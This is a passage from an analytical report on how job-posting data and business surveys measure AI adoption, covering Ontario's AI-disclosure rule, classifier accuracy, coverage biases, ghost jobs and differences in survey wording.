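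The pattern across occupations also points to the rule as the cause. The share rose in all 48 occupations that Woessner and Bernard tracked, by at least 10 points in 40 of them, and the median rise was 18 points. In technology postings it rose about as much as the average, whereas a surge in demand for AI skills would presumably have raised it most there. Some of the largest increases were in pharmacy, retail, and personal care and home health. Beauty, dental and veterinary postings barely changed, probably because many salons and clinics are small enough to be exempt.

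Woessner and Bernard conclude that in Ontario, and by extension in Canada, the tracker is now "primarily a metric capturing the use of AI by employers for recruitment". They think even 28% understates this use because of the exemptions and incomplete compliance.

The same law required most postings to state the expected pay. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Growth in Canadian Salary Transparency Driven by Two Provinces* (2026) reports that the share of Ontario postings with pay information rose from 49% just before the rule to 71% in June 2026. No occupation exceeded 90%, which supports the view that some employers were not yet complying. Unlike the AI statements, pay information hardly spread to other provinces. One likely reason is that a national employer can paste the same sentence about AI into every advertisement without losing anything, whereas publishing pay gives useful information to applicants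 and competitors. If so, a local rule on AI disclosure is particularly likely to distort figures elsewhere.

The new mentions in Ontario were accurate, and they revealed a good deal of AI adoption that postings had not shown before. But a pharmacist's posting with the new statement indicates AI use in the retailer's recruiting, not in its pharmacy. An analyst who still read the series as a measure of demand for AI skills would have concluded that Ontario had moved far ahead of every other economy in a few months.

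A similar break could occur in the United States. Since January 2026, Illinois employers that use AI in employment decisions have had to notify applicants and employees. The law firm Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that draft rules from May would have required these notices to appear in job postings, among other places, and to name the AI product and its vendor. The department postponed the rules in June, but employers must still give notice. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job Seeker Searches for AI Roles Have Grown* (2026) puts the US share at nearly 5% at the end of February, up from 4.2% two months earlier. The headline series can't show how much of a rise like this comes from notices about AI in hiring.

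### Counting only jobs that build AI

CSET narrows the question to AI development jobs, which it defines as roles that require specialised AI knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. A project manager on a team that builds AI counts, but a cloud database administrator who only maintains general infrastructure does not.

CSET's experts applied the definition to individual postings by asking whether the role contributes directly to developing an AI system and whether it requires technical AI skills. A posting counted if the role clearly contributed, regardless of whether it required the skills. If the contribution was uncertain, the posting counted only if it clearly required the skills. This is slightly looser than the written definition, which requires both.

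Many postings that sound like AI work turn out not to be for AI development when their duties are read. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita found that only 52% of postings for data scientists since 2010 were for AI development, compared with 66% for general AI engineers and 94% for machine learning engineers. For example, the classifier rejected a posting for a generative AI engineer whose main task was to teach clients about AI development.

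The classifier's accuracy is less certain across all postings than on its test set. Of the 108 test postings, 45 were AI development jobs. The classifier caught 43 of them (95.6%) and wrongly flagged seven of the other 63 (11%), so 86% of its 50 flags were right. That 11% rate can't hold for postings in general, because the classifier flagged only 0.8% of all postings in 2025. The test was harder than ordinary use, since the researchers had drawn extra postings that mention AI or machine learning.

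The false-flag rate among ordinary postings must therefore be below 1%. If it were 0.2%, about a quarter of the flags for 2025 would be wrong, and if it were 0.02%, only about one in forty would be. A test on 108 postings can't distinguish between these rates.

CSET's definition removes slogans and recruitment notices almost entirely, at the cost of leaving out everyone who only uses AI.

### Counting AI in job titles

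An employer may mention AI anywhere in the body of a posting but is likely to put it in the job title only if it matters to the job. Pawel Adrjan of Indeed Hiring Lab therefore used job titles to track AI across ordinary occupations. Indeed groups similar postings under standard titles, so that "Applied AI Engineer" and "AI Engineer – Urgently Needed" both become "AI Engineer". Adrjan called a standard title "AI-touched" if at least five of its postings in a quarter had AI in the employer's original title.

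The number of AI-touched job titles in the United States fell from 264 in early 2022 to 159 in 2023, then rose to 822 in the first quarter of 2026, when they made up 8.3% of all titles with at least five postings. Germany had 288, the most of the five European countries in the study. In the United States, 63% of AI-touched titles were outside technology, as were most of those in each of the five European countries except Spain.

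Notices about the use of AI in hiring rarely appear in job titles, so rules like Ontario's should have little effect on this method. But it counts job titles rather than postings, so a title with five AI postings adds as much as one with 5,000. The 8.3% is therefore not comparable with the Indeed AI Tracker's share of postings.

A job title that mentions AI can also mislead. Adrjan's examples include "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)", which seems to describe AI use at work, and "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included", which reads more like a perk. Adrjan accepts that some employers may add AI to a title to seem innovative. Some postings are for language specialists and other experts to produce or check training data for AI models. Such a posting for a lawyer could make it look as if AI is being used in legal work, even if no law firm has adopted it.

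Even identifying mentions of AI can be difficult. Adrjan left out Italy because "ai" is a common Italian word meaning "to the" or "at the". *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to score job titles and had to instruct it not to treat "first aid" as a mention of AI.

### Searching for named tools

Searching for specific techniques and products avoids most slogans, since a company doesn't need to mention a vector database to call itself "AI-first". But only 2% of the AI postings in Stahle's sample named ChatGPT, so a search for product names alone would miss most AI postings.

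In September 2024, Indeed Hiring Lab searched job postings for a short list of generative AI terms, such as "generative AI", "large language models" and "ChatGPT". It found no mentions in 22 occupational categories in Australia, 13 in Canada and 10 in the United Kingdom. The Australian categories included accounting, which ranks high on estimates of AI exposure. Hiring Lab noted that workers in such fields might well be using the tools. The absence of these terms shows only that employers didn't think the skill worth asking for.

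Longer keyword lists find more mentions of AI but also produce more false matches. In *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, Meisenbacher and Norlander (2026) merged the lists from earlier studies into 590 keywords and searched 32 million US postings from 2024 and 2025. The search returned 5.58 million sentences. Their standard example of a false match is "torch", which can mean a machine-learning library or a welder's tool. When they kept only sentences from postings with at least three matches, 251,000 remained, less than 5%.

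That choice made sense for their goal of compiling a clean catalogue of AI skills. It would be a poor way to measure adoption, because it would exclude a posting for an office manager with one sentence about using Copilot, just as it excludes postings for welders.

### Sorting postings with a language model

A language model can process the whole advertisement, so in principle it can distinguish a welding job from a programming job and an actual duty from a slogan. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used one to filter the results of a keyword search, so that they could identify firms building generative AI into their own operations and study what happened to junior jobs there.

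Their list of about 30 terms flagged 603,152 of 198.8 million US postings, or 0.30%. Some of the terms are ambiguous, because "Claude" is also a first name and "Gemini" is also a zodiac sign. The researchers then had a language model pick out postings for what they call "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to put generative AI into the firm's workflow or run it there. The model kept 131,845 postings, about 22% of those flagged.

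The keyword search was wrong almost four times out of five by that standard, but the standard is strict. Hosseini and Lichtinger told the model to exclude companies that produce AI, for example, so many of the rejected postings probably did involve AI work.

The researchers checked the result against workers' own job descriptions on LinkedIn. At firms with at least one integrator posting, the share of descriptions that mentioned AI terms rose by about 3.5 percentage points between early 2021 and late 2024, compared with 0.7 points at other firms. This is good evidence that the method separates firms that use more AI from firms that use less, but it doesn't show how often the model classified individual postings correctly.

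Direct tests of that kind tend to be small. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on the related task of deciding whether postings for machine-learning engineers asked for communication skills. When the model reported such a requirement, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 86% of the postings that had one. The percentages imply a test on about 50 postings, only 13 of which did not ask for communication skills, and the researchers used only postings on which human readers had agreed. Ambiguous postings, which cause most of the difficulty in interpreting AI mentions, are likely to be harder to classify.

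Meisenbacher and Norlander had models from OpenAI and Google label the same sentences, which gives some protection against one model's mistakes, although both could make the same one. They reported results for sentences that either model labelled as an AI skill and for sentences that both did. The gap between the two gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on judgement.

Ontario's rule allows a larger test than any of these. It changed what employers wrote in their postings much faster than the work itself could have changed, so a classifier that correctly identifies AI work should show almost no jump in Ontario in January 2026. Researchers could check this on thousands of postings without labelling any by hand.

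## Which employers and jobs the data miss or miscount

Job posting databases omit some jobs, list others twice, and assign others to the wrong employer or city. Some postings advertise jobs that don't exist. These errors would remain even if a classifier interpreted every mention of AI correctly. Because the AI posting share is a fraction, they matter most when they affect AI postings and other postings unequally.

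### Jobs that employers never advertise online

The usual benchmark in the United States is the government's monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which asks employers how many vacancies they have. Estimates of the share of these openings that online postings capture vary widely. *Review of Burning Glass Job-ad Data* (Lancaster, Mahoney-Nair and Ratcliff, 2019) cites an estimate of 60–70% for 2013. Burning Glass (now Lightcast) put its own figure at about 85% for 2016, and the company now claims an average of 99.1% since 2013.

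The two company figures compare total postings with total vacancies, so they don't show how many vacancies have a posting. If employers have 100 vacancies and advertise 70 of them online, a database with those 70 postings plus 29 duplicates or postings for non-existent jobs would also show 99%.

Many hires also happen without a recorded vacancy. Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* cites research by Steven Davis and colleagues, who found that more than 40% of hires occur at establishments that reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month. Some of those establishments may have advertised and filled a job within the month, so the figure is a rough guide to unadvertised hiring.

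The data mostly miss manual and service jobs, such as restaurant jobs advertised with a sign in the window. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change*, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) used Burning Glass postings to study how the Great Recession changed skill requirements, and checked which jobs the postings covered. According to Lancaster and colleagues' summary, computer and mathematical jobs were more than four times as common in the postings as in official employment figures. Management, finance and healthcare jobs were also overrepresented, while construction, transport, production and food jobs were underrepresented.

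Comparing postings with employment can exaggerate the bias, since employers advertise more jobs per worker in growing occupations. But another study in the same review, which used official vacancy surveys from four metropolitan areas, also found that computer jobs were overrepresented in postings and food service jobs underrepresented. The pattern is similar in Australia, where managers and professionals accounted for 52.8% of online advertisements in 2018 but only 36.2% of employment, according to *Adaptively selecting occupations to detect skill shortages from online job ads* (2019).

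This bias inflates the AI posting share because the jobs overrepresented online are the ones most likely to involve AI. Suppose computer jobs make up 3% of all vacancies but 12% of online postings, and that 20% of computer jobs mention AI, compared with 1% of other jobs. The true share is (3% × 20%) + (97% × 1%), or about 1.6%. The online share is (12% × 20%) + (88% × 1%), or about 3.3%, roughly twice the true share.

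Analysts can correct for occupations that are overrepresented in job postings by giving those postings less weight. Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021), in *Burning Glass Technologies’ data use in policy-relevant analysis*, compared postings from six countries with official employment by occupation for 2010–19 and proposed such weights. They judged the data especially useful for high-skill occupations. In the United Kingdom, researchers took a set of online advertisements that covered 40% of officially recorded vacancies and weighted it to match the official vacancy survey (*Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data*, 2021).

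Weights can't correct a bias within an occupation. If most online postings for claims analysts come from large insurers, giving all of those postings less weight leaves the mix of insurers unchanged. Some researchers avoid part of the problem by studying only jobs that employers usually advertise online, as *Complement or substitute* (2024) does with knowledge work.

### Different databases lean towards different sectors

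Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) compared Indeed postings with official vacancies in eight countries, using data from 2018 to 2022. Several of its results are the opposite of what Lancaster and colleagues report for Burning Glass.

| Sector | Burning Glass, United States | Indeed, eight countries |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Too few postings | Too many in all eight |
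| Finance | Too many | Usually too few |
| Health care | Too many | Usually too few |
| Manufacturing | Too many in some comparisons | Usually too few |
| Hotels and food service | Too few | Too few in all eight |

Part of the contrast may arise because Indeed sorts postings by occupation and Hiring Lab had to convert those occupations into sectors. Hiring Lab may therefore have counted a hospital receptionist under administration instead of health care. An analyst who switches from one provider to the other could see finance's share of AI postings fall even if banks are doing nothing differently.

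An excess of finance postings does not by itself change the AI share of postings within finance. A sector's measured share is too high when it advertises a larger fraction of its AI jobs online than of its other jobs. Suppose restaurants have 100 vacancies, two of them for data scientists at a chain's head office. If they advertise both of those online but only half of the other 98, the measured share is 2 out of 51, or 3.9%, instead of 2%. In defence, secrecy can lower the measured share by keeping AI jobs off public sites.

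Postings in general seem to reflect where jobs are better than what kind of jobs they are. Burning Glass reports a correlation of 98% between its postings and official employment across states, but only 62% across occupations. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD comparison of Lightcast with official vacancies in four countries, also finds a much closer match by region than by sector or occupation. But a high correlation across states is easy to achieve because California has more jobs of almost every kind than Wyoming, so it is weak evidence that the data place AI postings correctly.

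Missing jobs distort trends less than levels. Hershbein and Kahn found that the mismatch with official employment changed little between 2007 and 2015, and Burning Glass reports a correlation of 85% between its monthly totals and those in JOLTS. If the same jobs are missing every year, the share can be too high throughout and still rise at about the right time.

### A few large employers dominate

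Online postings also over-represent large firms. AI postings are far more concentrated, and 1% of firms placed almost 90% of those on Indeed. Indeed Hiring Lab found that half of the largest 1% of firms had at least one AI posting, compared with 11.1% of firms in the top third by size and 2.0% in the middle third.

A small number of firms can therefore move the national figure. At an AI share of 4.2%, 10,000 postings include 420 AI postings, about 378 of them from the top 1% of firms. If these firms cut their AI postings by a quarter and nothing else changes, the share falls to about 3.3%. This would look like a general retreat from AI, although the other 99% of firms had changed nothing. Sector figures are even more sensitive to individual firms, since one bank or retailer may account for much of its sector's AI hiring.

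Counting firms instead of postings stops large employers from dominating the total, but it still favours firms with many postings. One remedy is to draw the same number of postings, say ten, from every firm that has at least that many. This removes that advantage but leaves out the smallest firms. Recalculating a sector's share without its largest employer can also show whether the result depends on that employer.

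Among the smallest third of firms, the share with an AI posting more than quadrupled, from 0.3% in 2018 to 1.3% in 2025, while it roughly doubled among the largest third. A series dominated by large employers would barely show the growth among small firms.

### Hidden employers, uncertain places and wrong occupations

A staffing agency that recruits a machine-learning engineer for a hospital often leaves the hospital's name out of the advertisement. Lancaster and colleagues found that 21% of Burning Glass postings for Virginia in July 2017 had no employer name, which they attribute to staffing companies. Earlier national studies in their review found rates from 36% to about half. These figures are old and cover all postings, so the rate for AI jobs today could be quite different.

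When employer names are missing from postings, the data undercount firms that post AI jobs, especially small firms. If names were missing at random from 30% of postings, a firm with one AI posting would have a 30% chance of being left out of the count, compared with about 0.2% for a firm with five. When a staffing agency's name appears instead of the employer's, the data count the AI demand under staffing rather than the client's industry, just as they count a consultancy's advertisement under consulting.

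Researchers who need firm-level data usually drop postings that don't name the employer. This is reasonable if staffing agencies handle the same share of AI jobs as of other jobs, but few researchers can check whether they do. An analyst ranking sectors can at least report staffing and consulting separately, because their AI postings reflect demand in other sectors.

A company may also list its head office as the location of a job that someone will do from home or at a plant in another state. This inflates measured AI demand in headquarters cities and lowers it elsewhere, but doesn't affect the national share. Work Shift says that coding the actual place of work still takes significant effort, especially for remote and hybrid jobs. There is no good estimate of how many AI postings list the wrong location.

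Existing checks don't settle whether the locations in postings for AI jobs are accurate. Lancaster and colleagues found a city in 99% of the Virginia postings, and all the cities were in Virginia, but that test can't show whether the work is done there. A manual check of advertisements for physician assistants found very accurate locations, as one would expect for people who treat patients in person. AI jobs are often remote, so state or national figures are safer than city figures.

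The same check found a worse problem with occupations. Of the postings coded as physician assistant jobs, 23% were for other jobs, mostly because the software had taken "PA" to mean physician assistant when it stood for Pennsylvania or "professional association". Burning Glass later corrected the error throughout its archive. Work Shift reports that four public tools for turning job titles into detailed occupation codes were right only 30% to 49% of the time. Broad groups are easier to get right. Such errors tend to blur the differences between occupations, since some AI engineering jobs are coded as neighbouring occupations and vice versa.

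### Duplicates and stray text

Providers remove most copies of an advertisement, but estimates of how many remain differ. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* cites the Virginia review as showing that 29% of Burning Glass postings were duplicates, compared with 6% in data from the National Labor Exchange. The review supports a weaker conclusion. Lancaster and colleagues got 29% by comparing 13 fields, mainly the date, employer, location and broad occupation. They found no duplicates when they compared all 52 available fields apart from the identification number.

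The 29% is a poor estimate that could be too high or too low, because two different nursing jobs posted on the same day at one hospital could easily match on the shorter list, while a true copy that appeared a day later would not. The manual check of physician assistant postings found three duplicates in 40. Two of them were for a job that had stayed open for more than two months, longer than the period in which Burning Glass looked for copies.

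Duplicates inflate the number of AI postings but have little effect on their share of all postings unless AI jobs are copied much more often than others. If 40 of 1,000 postings were for AI jobs, and duplicates added 10% to those and 5% to the rest, the AI share would rise from 4% to only 4.2%. Undercounting openings may matter more. One advertisement can stand for many openings, and half of the apparent duplicates in Virginia's comparison data were for truck drivers, whom firms often hire in groups. Strict removal of duplicates reduces the count for such occupations, which makes AI jobs look more common.

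Collection software can also pick up text that the employer never wrote, such as a menu, a list of related jobs or a label added by the database. Lane (2026) reports in *Forty-Four Percent Of Job Postings Said Workday And The Word Was Ours* that 44% of the postings contained the name of Workday, a company that sells recruitment software, but the word had come from Lane's side rather than the employers'. Lane had already been publishing counts from job postings for several weeks, including a count of 380 companies that mentioned Claude.

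Stray page text almost always raises the AI posting share, and it can do so overnight. If a job site that carries 2% of all postings added a button reading "Ask our AI assistant" to every page, and the spider copied it, the national share would rise from 4% to almost 6%. Unlike employers' own slogans, this text is identical across unrelated employers on the same site, so analysts can find and delete sentences that many employers share before searching for keywords.

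### Changing sources and keyword lists

Data providers constantly change the set of websites they collect postings from. Burning Glass visited about 32,000 sites in 2013 and more than 50,000 by 2019, and *Pay and Beyond* (2025) gives about 65,000. When a provider adds sites, the AI share of postings rises if they specialise in technology jobs and falls if they carry mostly warehouse jobs.

Job boards can cause the same kind of break. Craigslist, an American classified advertising site, began charging employers $25 or more to post jobs in many areas where posting had been free. Lancaster and colleagues cite an estimate that the charge cut total advertisements in Help Wanted OnLine, another US series, by 12% and new ones by 22%. If none of the lost advertisements involved AI, a 12% fall in the total would raise a 4% AI share of postings to about 4.5%.

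Keyword lists are just as unstable. The Atlanta Fed's *By Degrees Measuring Employer Demand for AI Skills by Educational Requirements* (2025) found that 1.7% of US postings in Lightcast data required AI skills in 2024. Liu and Webber's Federal Reserve note, also based on Lightcast, gave 1.6% for 2025. The drop is more likely to reflect a difference in the skills counted than a fall in demand, because Indeed's series rose strongly in 2025.

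The standard precaution is to apply the same keyword list to every year, or to follow only employers that appear throughout. Hershbein and Kahn, for example, used a sample of firms that had posted both in 2007 and in 2010–15. But a fixed list gradually misses new tools, and a fixed group of employers leaves out start-ups. When a list has to change, calculating the share for the same year with both the old and new lists shows how much of the jump comes from the new words.

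### Ghost jobs

A ghost job is a posting for which the employer does not currently intend to hire. WFTV's *Survey shows 40% of companies admit to posting fake ‘ghost jobs’* (2026) gives two motives for posting them, building a pool of candidates for later and appearing to grow.

The 40% is a share of companies, and the share of postings could be very different. If 40% of companies post ghost jobs, and a tenth of those companies' postings are ghosts, then about 4% of all postings are ghosts, assuming the companies are of similar size. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Job Seekers Face Ghost Job Listings With No State Disclosure Rule*, estimates that a fifth to a third of US online listings are ghost jobs. That estimate includes jobs that employers have already filled, so it mixes deliberate ghosts with listings that employers forgot to take down.

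Ghost postings, which advertise jobs the employer isn't trying to fill, distort the measured AI share only if they are more or less common among AI postings than among others. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 postings are for AI jobs, a measured share of 5%, and that 250 of the 1,000 are ghosts. If a quarter of the AI postings are ghosts, the AI share of real jobs is also 5%. If 40% are, only 30 of the 750 real jobs involve AI, and the true share is 4%. If 10% are, the true share is 6%. Employers that post ghost jobs to appear to be growing might well choose AI jobs, but nobody has published a separate ghost rate for AI postings.

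The Ontario rules that introduced AI disclosure also require employers to state whether a public posting is for an existing vacancy. Researchers may soon be able to compare these statements in AI postings with those in all other postings. Osler's *Reminder For Ontario Employers* (2025) adds that employers must keep copies of their postings for three years and tell the people they interview whether they have made a hiring decision, which gives inspectors evidence to check.

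The answers will still need careful interpretation, because a firm may be recruiting honestly for a project next spring without an existing vacancy, and a firm with a real vacancy may be in no hurry to fill it. Elsewhere, analysts can exclude postings that stay open unusually long, but this also removes specialist jobs that are hard to fill. A better test is to use résumé data to match postings to later hires.

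### When total postings fall

The AI posting share can rise without a single additional AI posting. If 40 of 1,000 postings are for AI jobs, the share is 4%. If employers then withdraw 200 other postings, the same 40 out of 800 make 5%. In general:

new share ÷ old share = (1 + growth in AI postings) ÷ (1 + growth in all postings)

Hiring was weak in the United States in 2025, and postings on Indeed fell by 5.2% over the year. If the number of AI postings had not changed, this drop would have raised an AI share of postings from 4.0% to 4.2%. The effect is modest over one year but can be large over a longer period or in a shrinking sector. The first two columns below come from Indeed Hiring Lab and cover February 2020 to the end of 2025. The third is calculated from the formula.

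| Postings | AI postings | All postings | AI posting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | Up 134% | Up 6% | 2.2 times as high |
| Technology | Up about 45% | Down 34% | 2.2 times as high |

The AI share of postings rose by the same factor in both rows, but for different reasons. Across all sectors, employers posted more than twice as many AI jobs. In technology, they posted only about 45% more, and the rest of the increase in share came about because employers posted fewer other technology jobs. A ranking of sectors by growth in AI posting share would give the two the same rank.

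AI could be causing part of the fall in other postings, if firms are using it instead of hiring junior programmers. The share would then partly reflect firms' use of AI, though still not new demand for AI workers.

A recovery in hiring can lower AI's share of postings even if the number of AI postings holds steady. Inside INdiana Business (2026), in *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024*, puts the September figure at 7.5 million. The recovery is partial, and Indeed's index was about 103 in mid-September, still below its level of 106 at the end of 2025. If Indeed's total grew by the same 2.7% as official openings while AI postings stayed level, an AI share of 5.4% would fall to about 5.3%. Several such months could be mistaken for a loss of interest in AI. Publishing the number of AI postings next to the share, as Indeed Hiring Lab sometimes does, prevents this mistake.

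### Which errors matter for which use

The errors affect three uses of the data differently: estimating how common AI jobs are (the level), how fast they are spreading (the trend) and which sectors are ahead (the ranking).

| Error | Usual direction | Level | Trend | Sector ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs not advertised online | AI posting share too high | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Dominance of large firms | Large employers' AI hiring outweighs everyone else's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
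| Agencies and contractors | Too few AI-posting firms; AI demand moves to staffing and consulting | Yes | If outsourcing changes | Yes |
| Head-office addresses | Too much AI demand in headquarters cities | Local figures only | Local figures only | No |
| Wrong occupation codes | Differences between occupations too small | Occupation figures only | If the coding changes | Occupation rankings |
| Duplicates | AI counts too high; share little changed | Counts | If the rules change | Slightly |
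| Stray page text | AI posting share too high | Yes | Yes, in sudden jumps | Yes |
| Changing sources | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing keyword lists | Higher with a longer list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ghost jobs | AI counts too high; share could go either way | Yes | If their frequency changes | If it differs by sector |
| Falling total | Growth in AI demand looks too fast | No | Yes | Yes, if some sectors shrink faster |

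## How postings compare with surveys of firms and workers

Surveys that ask firms and workers whether they use AI provide a check on job postings. Liu and Webber found that 5.5% of firms in the Lightcast data had an AI posting in 2025, while about 10% of businesses that answered the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) said they had used AI. Indeed Hiring Lab's figure for November 2025 was similar, at 5.7% of firms, but the BTOS figure was then about 17%. The share of firms with AI postings was therefore about half the BTOS share in the first comparison and a third in the second. Most of the difference between the two comparisons arose because the Census Bureau changed its question that November.

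Both comparisons overstate how common AI job postings are relative to AI use. Liu and Webber counted a firm if it posted one AI job during the year, whereas the Census Bureau asked only about the previous two weeks. Both posting figures also leave out firms that advertised no jobs online. If half of all firms posted nothing, 5.5% of the rest would be less than 3% of all firms. The totals also don't show whether the firms that post AI jobs are the ones that report using AI.

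Multiplying the posting figure by a fixed constant is not a reliable way to estimate adoption. The constant would have been 1.8 before the Census Bureau changed its question and 3.0 afterwards, though the postings hardly changed. In Germany in 2021, it would have been about 2, based on Gonschor and Storm's postings and the ZEW survey.

### Three surveys and three answers

Surveys of AI adoption differ more from each other than job postings differ from BTOS. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three such surveys for late 2025.

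| Survey | Who answers | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Businesses, about 20,000 responses every two weeks | Firms that used AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000–6,000 individuals each quarter | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 business executives | Workers employed at firms that use AI | 78% |

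The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty every month but had asked these AI questions only once, in November 2025.

In principle, all three figures could be right. If 400 of a company's 1,000 employees work with AI, the company adds one firm to the first measure, 400 workers to the second and 1,000 to the third. Differences in weighting, question wording and respondents each explain part of the gap, some better than others.

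### Weighting

BTOS describes firms, and about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers. Suppose one firm employs 910 people and uses AI, while nine others employ ten people each and don't. Then 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers are at a firm that uses it.

Allen considers differences in what each survey counts and whom it samples the most important reason for the gap. Large firms use AI the most, and firms with at least 250 employees supplied 27% of responses to the Survey of Business Uncertainty, compared with 2% in BTOS.

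But weighting cannot explain most of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the BTOS answers by employment, which raises AI use from 18% to 32%. That closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' survey. Weighting also makes little difference within the executives' survey, where it raises the share of firms using AI from 69% to 78%. The rest of the gap must come from the questions, the people who answered them, or differences other than size between the sampled firms.

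### Question wording

The executives chose from a list of seven technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as text generation. A factory with an automated forklift could count as an AI user even if nobody in its offices used ChatGPT. Counting only firms that used large language models, the systems behind tools like ChatGPT, lowers the figure from 78% to 54%. The Real-Time Population Survey covers only generative AI, so it leaves out older uses such as a bank's fraud detection software.

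Respondents can count as AI users in all three headline figures without using it much. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35% had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. Counting only daily users would therefore give less than a third of the headline rate. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, respondents most commonly reported using AI for no more than an hour a week.

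The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) shows most clearly how much question wording matters. From September 2023 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", intending to record substantial use and not, for example, an employee drafting an email. On 17 November 2025 it began asking about AI "in any of its business functions".

Allen found that reported use rose by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. Those increases imply that reported use in manufacturing was 4.7% under the old wording (7.5 ÷ 1.59) and 12.2% under the new one, while in professional services it went from about 23% to 33%. Some of the rise was real growth in the weeks between the two sets of surveys, but probably not much, because national use had grown by only 3.9 points in the year to September 2025.

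The larger proportional jump in manufacturing makes sense because a furniture maker that uses AI only to write its advertisements could answer yes to the new question but not the old one. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI could already answer yes, since it uses AI to produce its service. The ratio of professional services' reported rate of AI use to manufacturing's therefore fell from almost five to less than three, though neither sector's actual use had changed much.

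The two wordings also suit different postings data. Liu and Webber's count of required AI skills suggests fairly intensive use, so the old question is the closer match. The Indeed AI Tracker also counts mentions of recruiting software. Recruiting is a business function but seldom part of what a firm sells, so the new question, which gives the larger gap, is the better comparison for Indeed's data.

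The Census Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that businesses surveyed from 19 October were asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. An executive order prompted the change. The examples also changed from techniques such as machine learning to business uses such as forecasting, pricing and customer service. The unfamiliar name might have reduced the number of yes answers, and the more practical examples might have increased it.

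The Census figures show no obvious break so far. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of those figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts AI use at 24.6% of businesses in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The latest figure covers the two weeks to 1 November 2026. In health care and social assistance, use fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the name changed, but this may be chance, because the sector's figures had moved by three points between consecutive surveys before.

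### Who answers

The person who fills in a BTOS form may not know whether colleagues use AI. In late 2025, 10–11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used it. Even if all of those businesses had used AI, the national share of businesses using it would have been only about 29%.

Respondents who wrongly believe that nobody at their firm uses AI are harder to detect, but a comparison of two surveys suggests that there are many. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms whose respondents said that workers use AI in their tasks account for 41% of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers say that they use generative AI. For both figures to be accurate, practically every worker at the firms reporting use would have to use AI, and practically nobody at other firms. It is much more likely that firms overlook some of their workers' use, though workers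 may also overstate it. The populations also differ a little, since BTOS covers only businesses with employees and leaves out farms.

Allen doubts that unapproved use by workers is still a major source of the differences, because executives report such high rates of adoption. This is a good argument about the executives' survey, but it applies less to BTOS, where the respondent might be a bookkeeper or an office manager.

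Executives probably know more about a firm's software and plans, but they may also feel pressure to present their firms as modern. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. About nine in ten executives said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Executives who were exaggerating to impress would presumably have claimed some benefits too, so it is more likely that many firms do use AI, but only a little. The executives who used AI themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week.

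Most businesses that receive the BTOS questionnaire don't return it. The response rate was about 10% when the Census Bureau ran its detailed AI questions from November 2025 to February 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. About 117,000 businesses answered, so random error is small, but the estimate will be biased if AI users are more or less likely to respond than non-users. A reported AI use rate of 18% would mean a true rate of about 31% if users were half as likely to respond, or about 10% if they were twice as likely. Weighting by size and industry can't fully correct for this, because AI users may still respond at a different rate from non-users of the same size in the same industry.

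BTOS remains the best of the three surveys to compare with a count of firms that post AI jobs, because it also counts firms. A count of postings that mention ChatGPT for ordinary office work is closer in subject to the Real-Time Population Survey, and the two are best compared by occupation.

### Large and small firms

The largest firms lead in AI in both postings and surveys, but by much more in postings. Willison averaged six BTOS surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. In each of the four size groups below 50 employees, the figure was between 21% and 24%, so the largest firms were less than twice as likely to use AI as the smallest. On Indeed, the top 1% of firms by number of postings were almost 40 times as likely to have an AI posting as the bottom third.

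The two sources group firms differently, one by number of employees and the other by number of postings, but that can't explain such a contrast. A business with three employees can subscribe to an AI tool today but may not advertise a job for years. Many businesses are this small, and they are slightly more likely to use AI than firms with 5 to 19 employees. Much of the gap in level between postings and BTOS must therefore come from small firms.

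Among the largest employers, the gap disappears or reverses. About 30% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in the surveys up to early 2026, while 49.9% of Indeed's largest advertisers had an AI posting. Many of those advertisers probably have far more than 250 employees, which would raise the share with an AI posting. Some of their postings may mention AI only in a slogan, and a large company's BTOS respondent may know little about its other departments. So a count of large employers with AI postings isn't necessarily a lower bound on the number that would report using AI in a survey.

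### Where sector rankings agree

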